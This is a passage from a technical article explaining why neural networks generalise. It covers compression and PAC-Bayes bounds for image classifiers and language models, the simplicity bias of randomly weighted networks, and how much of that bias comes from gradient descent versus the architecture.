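With 50,000 examples, the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by a percentage point or more is less than one in 20,000.

Next, divide the total permitted probability of failure, δ, among the hypotheses in proportion to a prior P that does not depend on the training data. Each hypothesis receives δP(h). Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives the margin for that hypothesis. The chance that at least one margin fails is no more than the sum of the individual chances, which is at most δ because the prior probabilities add up to no more than one. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

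R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

Because all the margins hold at once, training may choose h in any way at all.

If the class is finite and every hypothesis has the same prior probability, ln 1/P(h) is the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so the bound depends only on the size of the class. For the 973 conjunctions in Mitchell's sport problem, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 give a margin of 7 percentage points. With an unequal prior, the bound no longer depends on the size of the class, which can even be infinite if its members can be listed one by one. Unlikely hypotheses still have a guarantee, though with a wide margin, unlike excluded hypotheses, whose prior is zero.

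The prior can also be expressed as a code. Suppose each hypothesis has a codeword of L(h) bits and no codeword is the beginning of another. Then P(h) = 2^(−L(h)) is a valid prior, and ln 1/P(h) is L(h) × ln 2. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a hypothesis with a 1,000-bit codeword has a margin of about 0.08. At 10,000 bits the margin is about 0.26, and at a million bits it is 2.6, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

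The margin reaches 1 at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. The smallest of the CIFAR-10 networks in the random-label experiments had 1.2 million parameters, which take up about 38 million bits at the usual 32 bits each. This encoding would have to shrink more than 250-fold for the bound to be informative.

The formula also distinguishes real labels from random ones, unlike bounds based on the class alone. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes contains about 166,000 bits. Given the images, a hypothesis that reproduces the list can hardly ever have a codeword much shorter than that, so its margin is at least about 1.07. The bound is therefore vacuous for a network that has memorised random labels. This is correct because the network does no better than guessing on new images. For a network trained on true labels, the bound can be informative if the network compresses well.

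A common choice is the universal prior, in which P(h) is proportional to 2^(−K(h)) and K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity of h. K is uncomputable in general, but any compressed file that reproduces the model gives an upper bound on it. A file of C bits gives ln 1/P(h) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where the last term accounts for encoding the file's length. Wilson's method is therefore to train the model with any optimiser, measure its training error and compressed file size, and put both into the generalisation bound.

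### PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend the argument from single hypotheses to distributions. Training now produces a distribution Q over hypotheses, and predictions come from hypotheses drawn at random from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

Here E_Q is the average over hypotheses drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same draws. It measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the result is close to the earlier bound.

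Spreading Q over more hypotheses can make the guarantee tighter. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses fit equally well and each has a prior probability of one in a million. If Q selects just one of them, the penalty in the bound is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. If Q chooses among them uniformly at random, the penalty is only ln 1,000, or 6.9, because together they hold a thousandth of the prior. PAC-Bayes bounds can therefore be tighter for solutions in flat regions of parameter space, where many nearby settings work about as well. However, the guarantee applies to the average error of networks drawn at random from Q, not to the particular network that training produced.

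### Bounds for image classifiers

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy published the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network, which guaranteed an error of at most 16.1 per cent on a two-class version of a handwritten-digit task. The bound applied to a network with random weights, as PAC-Bayes bounds usually do. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained a guarantee for ImageNet by compressing trained networks, but described its bounds as "far from tight". It guaranteed an error of at most 96.5 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for random guessing among the 1,000 classes.

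Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further by building compression into training. They set the full list of weights to θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is the starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a much shorter list of numbers. They trained only w, then rounded its entries to a few learned values and gave the most common values the shortest codes. Harder tasks need a longer w, so the compressed file grows with the difficulty of the data.

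They calculated each bound in two ways. The first used a prior chosen without any of the data. The second used part of the training set to fit the prior and calculated the bound on the rest. The table gives the guaranteed maximum error in per cent.

| Data set | Prior chosen without data | Prior fitted to part of the data | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 11.6 | 1.4 | 90 |
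| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 32.8 | 10.1 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 16.6 | 90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6 | 44.4 | 99 |
| ImageNet | 93.5 | 40.9 | 99.9 |

The 16.6 per cent figure for CIFAR-10 is more impressive but explains less about generalisation. A prior fitted to part of the training set is already a trained network, and the remaining examples act much like a test set for it. Lotfi and colleagues found that evaluating this network on those examples and adding a simple Hoeffding margin gave guarantees comparable to those of the full method. They therefore argue that priors chosen without data are more useful for understanding generalisation. With such a prior, the CIFAR-10 figure is 58.2 per cent, about 52 points above the test error of Bazinet and colleagues' uncompressed residual network. The comparison is rough, because the guarantee covers only the compressed network, which may well make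 more errors.

Bazinet and colleagues extended such guarantees to the original network. They train a simpler surrogate that has its own bound, then measure how often the two networks disagree on images that neither has trained on, which need not be labeled. The original network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the disagreement rate.

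For the residual network with a test error of 5.84 per cent, a compressed surrogate gave an error bound of 35.06 per cent, and a PAC-Bayes surrogate gave 28.13 per cent. The tightest bound, 17.36 per cent, came from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the remainder. Most of the tightness of these bounds again comes from held-out data. The compressed surrogate had already trained on half of the training set before the stage of training that counts towards its bound, and it improved little, if at all, during that stage.

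These bounds are of interest mainly for what they might explain, since a labelled test set is enough to bound a network's error. With 10,000 test images and the same 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee an error of at most about 7.4 per cent for the same network.

### Language models

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln p, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each), where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that losses are bounded and independent, and neither assumption holds here. The loss has no upper limit, because p can be arbitrarily close to zero, and tokens in the same document depend on one another.

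Prediction smoothing bounds the otherwise unbounded loss by replacing each token's probability p with (1 − α)p + α/V, where V is the vocabulary size and α is a small constant. No token's probability can then fall below α/V, so the loss cannot exceed ln(V/α).

The first non-vacuous bounds for language models (Lotfi and others, 2023) used smoothing and treated whole documents as the independent examples. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the bound required compressing the model more than 100-fold, which badly damaged its performance. The guarantee covered only this compressed model, not the better one that people would use.

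Later work counts tokens instead of documents, which provides far more examples. For each context in the training data, it compares the actual loss on the next token with the expected loss if that token were drawn again from the true distribution. Given everything that came before, the difference between the two averages zero. These differences therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and their average obeys inequalities much like Hoeffding's even though they aren't independent. The resulting guarantee is narrower because it covers new continuations of the contexts in the training data, not entirely new documents.

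Finzi and colleagues improved the bound by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. Let C be the complexity per token, which is the code length of the model in nats divided by the number of training tokens, plus a negligible term. The leading part of earlier bounds grew with √C, but theirs grows with C, which is much smaller when C is well below one:

Guaranteed loss = training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

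Σ reflects the variation in the loss, √(2C) is a penalty for smoothing, and the quantisation gap is the loss added by storing each parameter in only a few bits.

They give typical values for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. With a vocabulary V of 50,000 and three bits per parameter, C is about 1/9, and the guaranteed loss is about 1.8 nats above a training loss of around 2. A bound becomes vacuous at ln V, about 11 nats, which is the loss from uniform guessing, so this guarantee is far from vacuous. It is also far from tight, because when a language model sees its data about once, the true gap is very small compared with the other parts of its loss, and nearly all of the 1.8 nats is slack.

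Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia family of open models, from 70 million parameters upwards, storing each parameter in four bits. They left out the largest, 12-billion-parameter model because it could not be converted successfully. The guarantees cover the smoothed, four-bit versions and improve with model size, since larger models have a lower training loss, less variation in the loss and a smaller quantisation gap. The largest term, C ln V, stays constant because the numbers of bits and tokens per parameter are both fixed. Counting parameters in this way cannot show whether a larger model has learned a simpler function.

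### Coding the training instead of the weights

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid counting parameters by describing how to train the model. A student and a teacher start out identical, and the teacher learns from real data. At each step the student uses reproducible random numbers to generate numbered candidates for its next training batch. A selection rule picks one candidate so that the result is distributed like a sample from the teacher. The student trains on it, and the code records only the candidate's number. Anyone with the starting weights and the recorded numbers can repeat the training and recover the student exactly, without the teacher.

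A step takes about KL(Q‖P) bits, where Q is now the teacher's distribution and P the student's. These bits are needed because the teacher has learned things the student has not. If the two distributions agree, the step takes almost no bits, however many parameters the models have and however unpredictable the text is.

The bounds are tighter than those from an idealised version of the earlier method that stores every parameter in four bits with no loss of accuracy. For a student with 247 million parameters, trained on web text one character at a time, the guaranteed loss was 0.26 nats above the training loss. This is not directly comparable with the 1.8 nats for the earlier bound, because the vocabulary had only 96 characters and random guessing would give a loss of about 4.6 nats. The guarantee covers the distilled student but not the teacher, although their losses are close.

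Larger models needed shorter codes to reach the same loss, across a roughly 100-fold range of parameter counts. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code kept growing and the best guarantee came after about one pass through the data, so the bound predicted the overfitting that repetition causes.

Qiu and colleagues calculated the lengths of these codes without transmitting them, because finding the right candidates would take time that grows exponentially with the disagreement between teacher and student. This does not invalidate the bound, which requires only that a code of that length exists.

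### Models trained on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained guarantees for Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. They trained a teacher model in the usual way, then distilled it into a student that differs from the original model in only 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. These changes take up between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte.

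The model samples its tokens, which adds randomness beyond that from the choice of questions. Zhu and colleagues rewrite this sampling as a deterministic function of random noise, where the noise is independent of the model. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the noise as well as to the questions. With 64 answers per question, the noise adds little to the margin.

For mathematics, the main penalty is about 7.7 percentage points, based on 7,726 bits and 456,285 training questions. Smaller terms for the random answers and for testing only a sample of the questions bring the total to about 11 points. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The student retained 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy, but the guarantee does not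 cover the teacher.

These are among the tightest bounds for any large model, largely because the prior is centred on an already capable model. The four billion original parameters add nothing to the bound because they are the same for every hypothesis. The bound therefore covers only what the extra training added and does not explain why the original model generalises. It also requires the original model to be independent of the training questions, which came from public collections. If the makers of Qwen3.5 had already trained it on those questions, the guarantee would not strictly hold.

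### What a tight bound reveals about the network

A tight bound does not by itself show that the network is biased towards simple functions, or that this bias is why it generalises. Wilson notes that the bound holds for any prior, even one that the model never used. The prior divides the proof's allowance for error among the hypotheses. If one training procedure searched for compressible functions and another arrived at the same function by accident, the same guarantee would apply to both.

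A tight bound establishes that the solution has a short description under a code fixed in advance, though some critics regard the choice of code as a hard bias in disguise. Almost no labelling of 50,000 images has such a description, so the bound shows that the data contain a pattern and that the architecture can express it compactly. It does not explain why training finds the compact solution. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own work, which shows that language models have low complexity but does not explain why.

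Compression during training weakens the inference further. Lotfi and colleagues confined training to a small random subspace, and Zhu and colleagues allowed only 3,984 numbers to change. Both groups imposed these hard limits to obtain a short code. The success of the restricted networks shows that training can reach good compressible solutions, but an unrestricted network might reach a different kind of solution. Requential coding is better evidence on this point because its student trains all of its weights. But the student learns from samples that the teacher's distribution determines, so the code length does not directly measure what the teacher learned.

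A bound that captures the cause of generalisation should change when, and only when, generalisation changes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, applied this test to many measures and found that most failed. The path norm, a popular measure of weight size, changed by several orders of magnitude when they switched optimisers, although test error hardly changed. A PAC-Bayes measure with a prior centred on all-zero weights was more stable, but gave almost the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty.

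They also criticise Lotfi and colleagues' bound, finding that its complexity term stays flat as the training set grows. If so, the guarantee improves with more data mainly because the formula divides by n, and we can infer little from it about how the learned function changes.

The measure that did best in Zhang and Louis's tests takes its prior from the network. It uses the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a function that fits the training data, and the lower that probability, the weaker the guarantee. The resulting bound was close to the measured error, ranked the three data sets correctly and rose steadily as they corrupted more of the labels. This is better evidence that the architecture supplies a useful preference, because the prior comes from the network, not from a compression scheme that researchers chose. But the calculation leaves out training, so it cannot capture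 any preference that the optimiser adds or any change in the features the network learns to detect.

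## Which functions random network weights produce

The measure that did best in Zhang and Louis's tests uses a prior over functions that comes from choosing weights at random. In small networks, researchers can observe this prior directly by counting how often each function appears, which shows an architecture's soft bias before training. In some networks, they can also weaken the bias without changing which functions the network can represent. Doing so is the closest available test of whether soft bias or limits on what a network can represent determine what it learns.

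### Counting functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. An experimenter samples it by repeatedly drawing all the weights at random from a fixed distribution, running the network on every possible input and recording the outputs. The fraction of draws that produce a function f estimates its probability, P(f).

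Random weights make even a single unit compute some functions far more often than others. Consider a unit that takes seven bits and outputs 1 if their weighted sum exceeds zero. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, all seven are negative in one draw out of 128 on average, and the unit then outputs 0 for every input. A uniform choice among the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) yes-or-no functions of seven bits would almost never produce this constant function. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes a proof that such a unit is equally likely to output 1 on any number of inputs from 0 to 127, although far more functions have a balanced mix of outputs than a lopsided one. Part of this unevenness comes from a hard limit, because a single unit cannot compute most of the 2^128 functions.

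In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) largely removed that limit. Their network had seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output, with about 2,000 parameters. Its hidden units were ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if positive and zero otherwise. The researchers checked that the network could express almost all of the 2^128 functions, then drew up to 10 billion random settings of its weights.

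A few functions came up repeatedly. The probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, under which the function ranked r by frequency has probability 1/(r ln N), where N is the total number of functions. With N = 2^128, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1 per cent, more than 10^36 times its share under a uniform choice. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and changing the distribution of the weights hardly affected the curve of probability against rank. If the law holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can cover only about the first ten of these, so the rest of the range is extrapolated.

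To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues listed a function's outputs in numerical order of the inputs, which gives a string of 128 bits. They then applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, based on a method of file compression. It reads through the string and counts how many phrases it needs if it can copy earlier material. Each phrase adds 7 to the score, which is an average of reading the string forwards and backwards, and a string of identical bits scores 7. Every function with a high probability had a low score. The results fitted an upper limit of the form

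P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the measured complexity and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

### Why simple functions have more weight settings

In an overparameterised network, many weight settings produce each function, and the number is larger for functions that leave more of the weights free. If each of the 41 parameters in the network from the three-bit example could have only two values, a function that depends on ten of them having particular values would leave 31 free, so 2^31 settings would produce it. A function that needs 30 particular values would have 2^11 settings, about a millionth as many. A constant function constrains few parameters, because the output is constant whenever the last unit's threshold is too high for the hidden units to reach, whatever their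 own weights are.

Kolmogorov complexity gives a more general argument. As in the compression bounds, probabilities can be turned into codewords, so anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights can, in principle, give common functions short codewords. A function that appears once in a thousand draws can be described in about ten bits, plus a description of the network. The network's description is short compared with that of a typical function, because it only has to specify how to fill in the weights and calculate the output. A common function must therefore be simple, as expressed by the upper limit on P(f).

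This argument does not prove that a network produces some functions more often than others, because the limit would also hold if all 2^128 functions were equally probable. Nor does it prove that every simple function is common. The preprint by Mingard and colleagues gives the example of a very simple function of five bits, which outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal. It did not appear once in 100 million random draws. Functions like this have little probability in total, but they show that "simple" is only a rough description of the functions that random weights tend to produce.

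### Weakening the preference but keeping the limit

Early sampling experiments could not show that the preference caused good generalisation, because researchers had no way to change it much. In a ReLU network, changing the size of the weights has little effect on it. If the units have no thresholds, multiplying every weight by the same positive number only multiplies the output by a positive number, so every yes-or-no answer stays the same.

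In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of the preprint, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore used tanh units, which squash their summed inputs into the range from −1 to 1. Their network had seven input bits and ten layers of 40 units, enough to express all 2^128 Boolean functions of those bits. They drew the weights from a bell curve and varied its spread, σ, from 1 to 8. Every weight setting remains possible at any spread, so changing σ leaves the hypothesis space the same and changes only the probabilities within it.

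With large weights, each layer amplifies small differences between inputs, so after several layers two similar inputs can give unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. The preprint proves that the preference disappears in the limit of infinite width, depth and weight size. Each output is then an independent fair coin toss, so all functions are equally probable.

The preference has to be strong because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), their combined probability is proportional to

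2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

When a is 1, the two factors cancel and all levels of complexity are equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this pattern at σ = 1. If a falls to 0.9, functions of complexity 120 are together 1,024 times as probable as functions of complexity 20. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), reports that a is 1 outside the chaotic regime and less than 1 inside it. Zipf's law also follows when a is 1. About 2^K functions are at least as simple as one of complexity K, so that function's rank is about 2^K and its probability is inversely proportional to its rank.

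Mingard and colleagues estimate that at σ = 8 the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But complex functions were so much more numerous that most random draws produced complex functions.

To see whether this affected learning, they trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks got all 64 right, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. For simple target functions, the networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ = 8. This advantage shrank for more complex targets, and both kinds of network did badly on the most complex ones. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2^64 functions consistent with the training data did no better than chance, even on simple targets.

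Every learner has the same average accuracy over all possible functions, so a preference that improves accuracy on simple functions must lower it on others. The loss can be small for any one function, since around half of all functions are close to the maximum complexity, but it can also be noticeable. According to the preprint, networks can do worse than chance on parity, the function that outputs 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd.

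Mingard and colleagues also trained learners on 100 of the 128 inputs under a hard limit, discarding every solution whose complexity exceeded a cut-off. A cut-off below the target's complexity usually made it impossible to fit the training data, and test error was lowest when the cut-off equalled the target's complexity. Above that point, the uniform learner's error rose linearly with the cut-off. The classical guarantee for a finite class predicts this, because each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions and adds (ln 2)/100, or 0.7 percentage points, to the guaranteed error.

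Raising the cut-off above the target's complexity made little difference for the network with σ = 1, because it never found a solution with a complexity above about 70 in 10,000 samples. The hard limit was almost irrelevant for this network, which already had a strong preference, although it was essential for the learner with no preference. The limit also works well only if someone knows the target's complexity in advance, while the network did well without that information.

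The initial weights might affect the result in another way, by changing how training proceeds. Mingard and colleagues therefore combined the sampled probabilities with a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. This calculation did not use gradient descent, yet it predicted the main differences in complexity between the functions that the two kinds of network learned. That makes the prior a better explanation than an effect of the training process, at least for this small problem.

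The pattern was similar for images. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose with the spread of the initial weights and with depth, both of which push a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. Giving a quarter or half of the training digits wrong labels narrowed the gap in test error between networks with strong and weaker biases toward simple functions, as more complex targets had in the Boolean experiments.

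### What sets the preferred complexity

The tanh results suggest that a preference for simplicity is not a property of neural networks in general. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this by drawing random weights for many architectures. Most of their networks had two continuous inputs, so the researchers could evaluate each one on a grid and view its function as a greyscale image. Their main measure of complexity is the average frequency of the waves that make up the image, weighted by each wave's strength, so an image that looks like static scores higher than a smooth one. Measures based on polynomials and on compression gave closely related results.

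Each architecture had a characteristic level of complexity, which was not always low. The following components affected it:

| Component | What it does | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Outputs positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero | Low at any depth or weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine unit | Passes the sum through a curve or wave | Rises sharply with depth and weight size |
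| Layer normalisation | Rescales a layer's values to a mean of zero and a variance of one | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connection | Adds a layer's input to its output | Low at any depth |
| Multiplicative interaction | Multiplies internal values by one another, as attention layers do | Higher, even with ReLUs |
| Extra width | Adds units to each layer | None |

The last row is the most relevant to overparameterisation. Extra units enlarge the set of functions a network can represent, but in these tests they did not make a randomly chosen function more complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that adding hidden layers to their ReLU network, up to two, made complex functions more common, probably because the network could express more of them. Further layers barely changed its expressive power and made simpler functions more likely.

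Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its parameters directly set the strength and position of each wave, so random settings produce something like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but they found that it generalised too poorly to be useful in practice. Gradient descent alone therefore did not supply a useful preference.

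In another test, training started from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture that favours simple ones. The trained network did not end up with a complex function. This suggests that the complexity of the starting function does not by itself determine the result. The architecture shapes both which functions random weights produce and which functions training can easily find.

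### When simplicity hurts

A bias toward simple functions should be a handicap when the true function is complex. Teney and colleagues trained networks to determine whether the sum of a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, when divided by M, left a remainder of at most half of M. Smaller values of M make the answer alternate more often as the sum grows. A ReLU network learned the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4 it could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones, so the failure came from its bias rather than a lack of capacity. Some networks with other activation functions (the functions that units apply to their weighted sums of inputs) learned all three versions when the researchers multiplied those weighted sums by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for the tasks that alternated more often. Other activation functions failed with every constant, so matching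 the target's complexity is not enough to learn the task.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, then searched automatically for better activation functions. They represented each function as a curve through about 50 adjustable points, so it could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network with the function fixed, and an outer loop moved the points to improve accuracy on examples the network had not trained on. Each round used new initial weights and a new split of the data, so that the function they found would also work in later training runs.

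The search brought little improvement in image classification. Starting from a ReLU, it found a function very similar to GELU, a smoothed ReLU already in wide use. Starting from a flat line, it found a wave-like function that worked about as well. Standard activation functions seem close to the best available for this task, possibly because researchers developed them largely by trial and error on images.

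The search found clearer improvements on other tasks:

- **Predicting a number.** The networks saw the same images but had to output the class as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. Learned activation functions improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.
- **Tables of data.** On 16 data sets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees. Learned activation functions closed the gap by allowing the abrupt changes that trees produce. The best level of complexity varied, and on some of the data sets it was low enough for ReLUs to do well.
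- **Misleading shortcuts.** Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either was enough to determine the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit and scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function shifted them towards the photograph, although with enough training they eventually relied mainly on the simpler features.
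- **Arithmetic and similar operations.** On one modular addition task, networks with a learned activation function reached high test accuracy about ten times faster. A single activation function learned on 22 such tasks together averaged 61.5 per cent accuracy across them, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLU.

These comparisons are less clean than the one with tanh networks, because changing the activation function of a network of fixed size can also change which functions it can represent. They still show that only particular network designs are biased toward simple functions. The success of those designs depends on the data as well as on the bias.

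### From 128 inputs to real tasks

Researchers can count functions directly only when there are very few inputs. Seven input bits allow more functions than anyone could sample, and each additional bit squares the number. For larger networks, researchers consider only a limited set of inputs and estimate probabilities indirectly. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a Gaussian process to approximate how likely a convolutional network with random weights was to produce different labellings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The more probable labellings were again simpler, this time measured by how often a small change to an image changes its label.

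As with Wilson's Gaussian process, the true labels were far more probable than partly randomised ones, which suggests that the network's bias suits the data. The approximation also gave a bound on test error. For a convolutional network trained on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the bound was 48.5 per cent and the measured error was 32.0 per cent. But the bound depends on the assumed spread of the weights. When Valle Pérez and colleagues used the much smaller spread they had measured in trained networks, the bounds rose above 50 per cent, the error expected from guessing between two classes.

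Complexity is also hard to measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared five measures and found that they agreed broadly but differed on individual functions. The string 101010… has the maximum entropy, because it contains equal numbers of ones and zeros, but its Lempel-Ziv complexity is low. The Lempel-Ziv score depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, even though that order is not part of the function. Networks also generalised better than chance on some functions with the maximum Lempel-Ziv score, so they must favour some kinds of regularity that this measure misses.

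Mingard's thesis offers a measure of complexity closer to how a network works, the length of the shortest formula that uses OR to join groups of conditions linked by AND. Parity is easy to describe in words, but for seven bits such a formula needs 64 groups of seven conditions each. In a simplified network whose weights correspond exactly to these formulas, random weights strongly favour functions with short formulas. Choosing a measure to suit the architecture makes it easier to predict which functions the network will favour, but does not explain why those functions should describe the world well.

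A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible inputs of just two tokens, so nobody can list its output for every input, the way Valle Pérez and colleagues did for networks with seven-bit inputs. Teney and colleagues instead generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, drawing new random weights for each sequence. The sequences were relatively simple. Replacing the usual activation function with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex, much as in the small networks.

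This evidence is weaker than that from the Boolean experiments. Each sequence shows the model's response to only a few inputs, and the models always output the most probable next token, which may itself encourage repetition. An untrained model also contains no knowledge of language, so its tendency to produce repetitive sequences is little evidence of which grammar it would learn from text. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the optimiser adds during training.

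## How much of the preference comes from training

A trained network's soft bias has two possible sources. One is the share of weight space that each function occupies. The other is the path that gradient descent takes to weights that fit the data. If the first source were enough, almost any method of finding weights that fit would generalise about as well as gradient descent. Researchers have tested this by drawing weights at random until they find some that fit. The resulting networks predict much better than chance, but usually worse than well-trained ones.

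### The implicit bias of gradient descent

An optimiser's implicit bias is its preference, which nobody specified, for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. The simplest case is linear regression. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and output 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input, so gradient descent can move the weights only along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 2), which has the smallest sum of squares of all the perfect fits.

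The same reasoning works for any number of weights and examples. Gradient descent from zero reaches only weighted sums of the training inputs, and only one such sum can fit the training data perfectly. Any other perfect fit adds to this sum a component at right angles to all the inputs, which increases the norm without changing the predictions on the training data.

This preference depends on the training procedure. If gradient descent starts from (4, −2) instead, it ends at (5, 0). A method that starts from zero but changes only the weight with the steepest gradient ends at (0, 2.5). For a new input of (1, 0), the three solutions predict 1, 5 and 0, although they share the same hypothesis space and data.

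Classifiers usually minimise a different loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, the score for the correct label minus the score for the wrong one. This loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights after it has classified every example correctly. The examples with the smallest margins then dominate the loss. An example with a margin of 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 10. In a linear classifier, the weights gradually turn towards the maximum-margin solution, the direction that keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes.

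*An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) summarises both results and adds a third, that gradient descent on linear networks favours low-rank matrices. However, most of these theorems cover one kind of network at a time, and many assume that training converges, as *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) points out. The theorems show that an optimiser can add a preference, but they don't establish how much that preference contributes in practical networks.

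### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks without gradients. Their simplest method, guess and check, draws all the weights at random and repeats until a set classifies every training example correctly. Any preference in the result must come from the architecture and the distribution the weights are drawn from. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, the ones that generalise well take up much more space than the rest. Gradient descent would then find good solutions mainly because there are so many of them.

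The slides for Chiang, Ni and colleagues' talk *Loss landscape is all you need* describe the main experiment, which used a version of LeNet (a small convolutional network) with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had to separate two classes of handwritten digits (MNIST) or photographs (CIFAR-10) after seeing between 2 and 32 training images. The same network could fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, so its hypothesis space contained bad fits. Guess and check still matched the test accuracy of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples.

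The match held only between networks with similar training loss, measured after rescaling the weights. According to the slides, SGD would do much better without this restriction, because guessing mostly finds solutions with a higher loss. This is a serious limitation because, after rescaling, a low loss roughly corresponds to large margins. SGD tends to produce large margins, so comparing networks with equal losses removes part of the optimiser's contribution.

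*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks per method, 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and no restriction on the loss. SGD averaged 83.6 per cent on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8 per cent. But SGD had started from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. Such weights produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as the network labels the training images correctly, and SGD practically stops while the margins are still small. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this network leaves its classifications unchanged.

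Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, and it improved almost all of them. The solutions SGD tends to find must therefore occupy only a small part of the space of perfect fits. But random guessing would score 50 per cent on this task, so guess and check achieved about 33 of the 46 percentage points by which SGD beat chance, without using gradients.

Changing the size of the network further separated the effects of the optimiser and the architecture. In LeNet, a multilayer perceptron and a small residual network, extra width improved the results of SGD but made little difference to guess and check. The probability that random weights fit the training images also stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Extra layers made guess and check worse and left SGD either unchanged or worse, so Peleg and Hein attribute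 the effect of depth to the architecture, at least for such small training sets.

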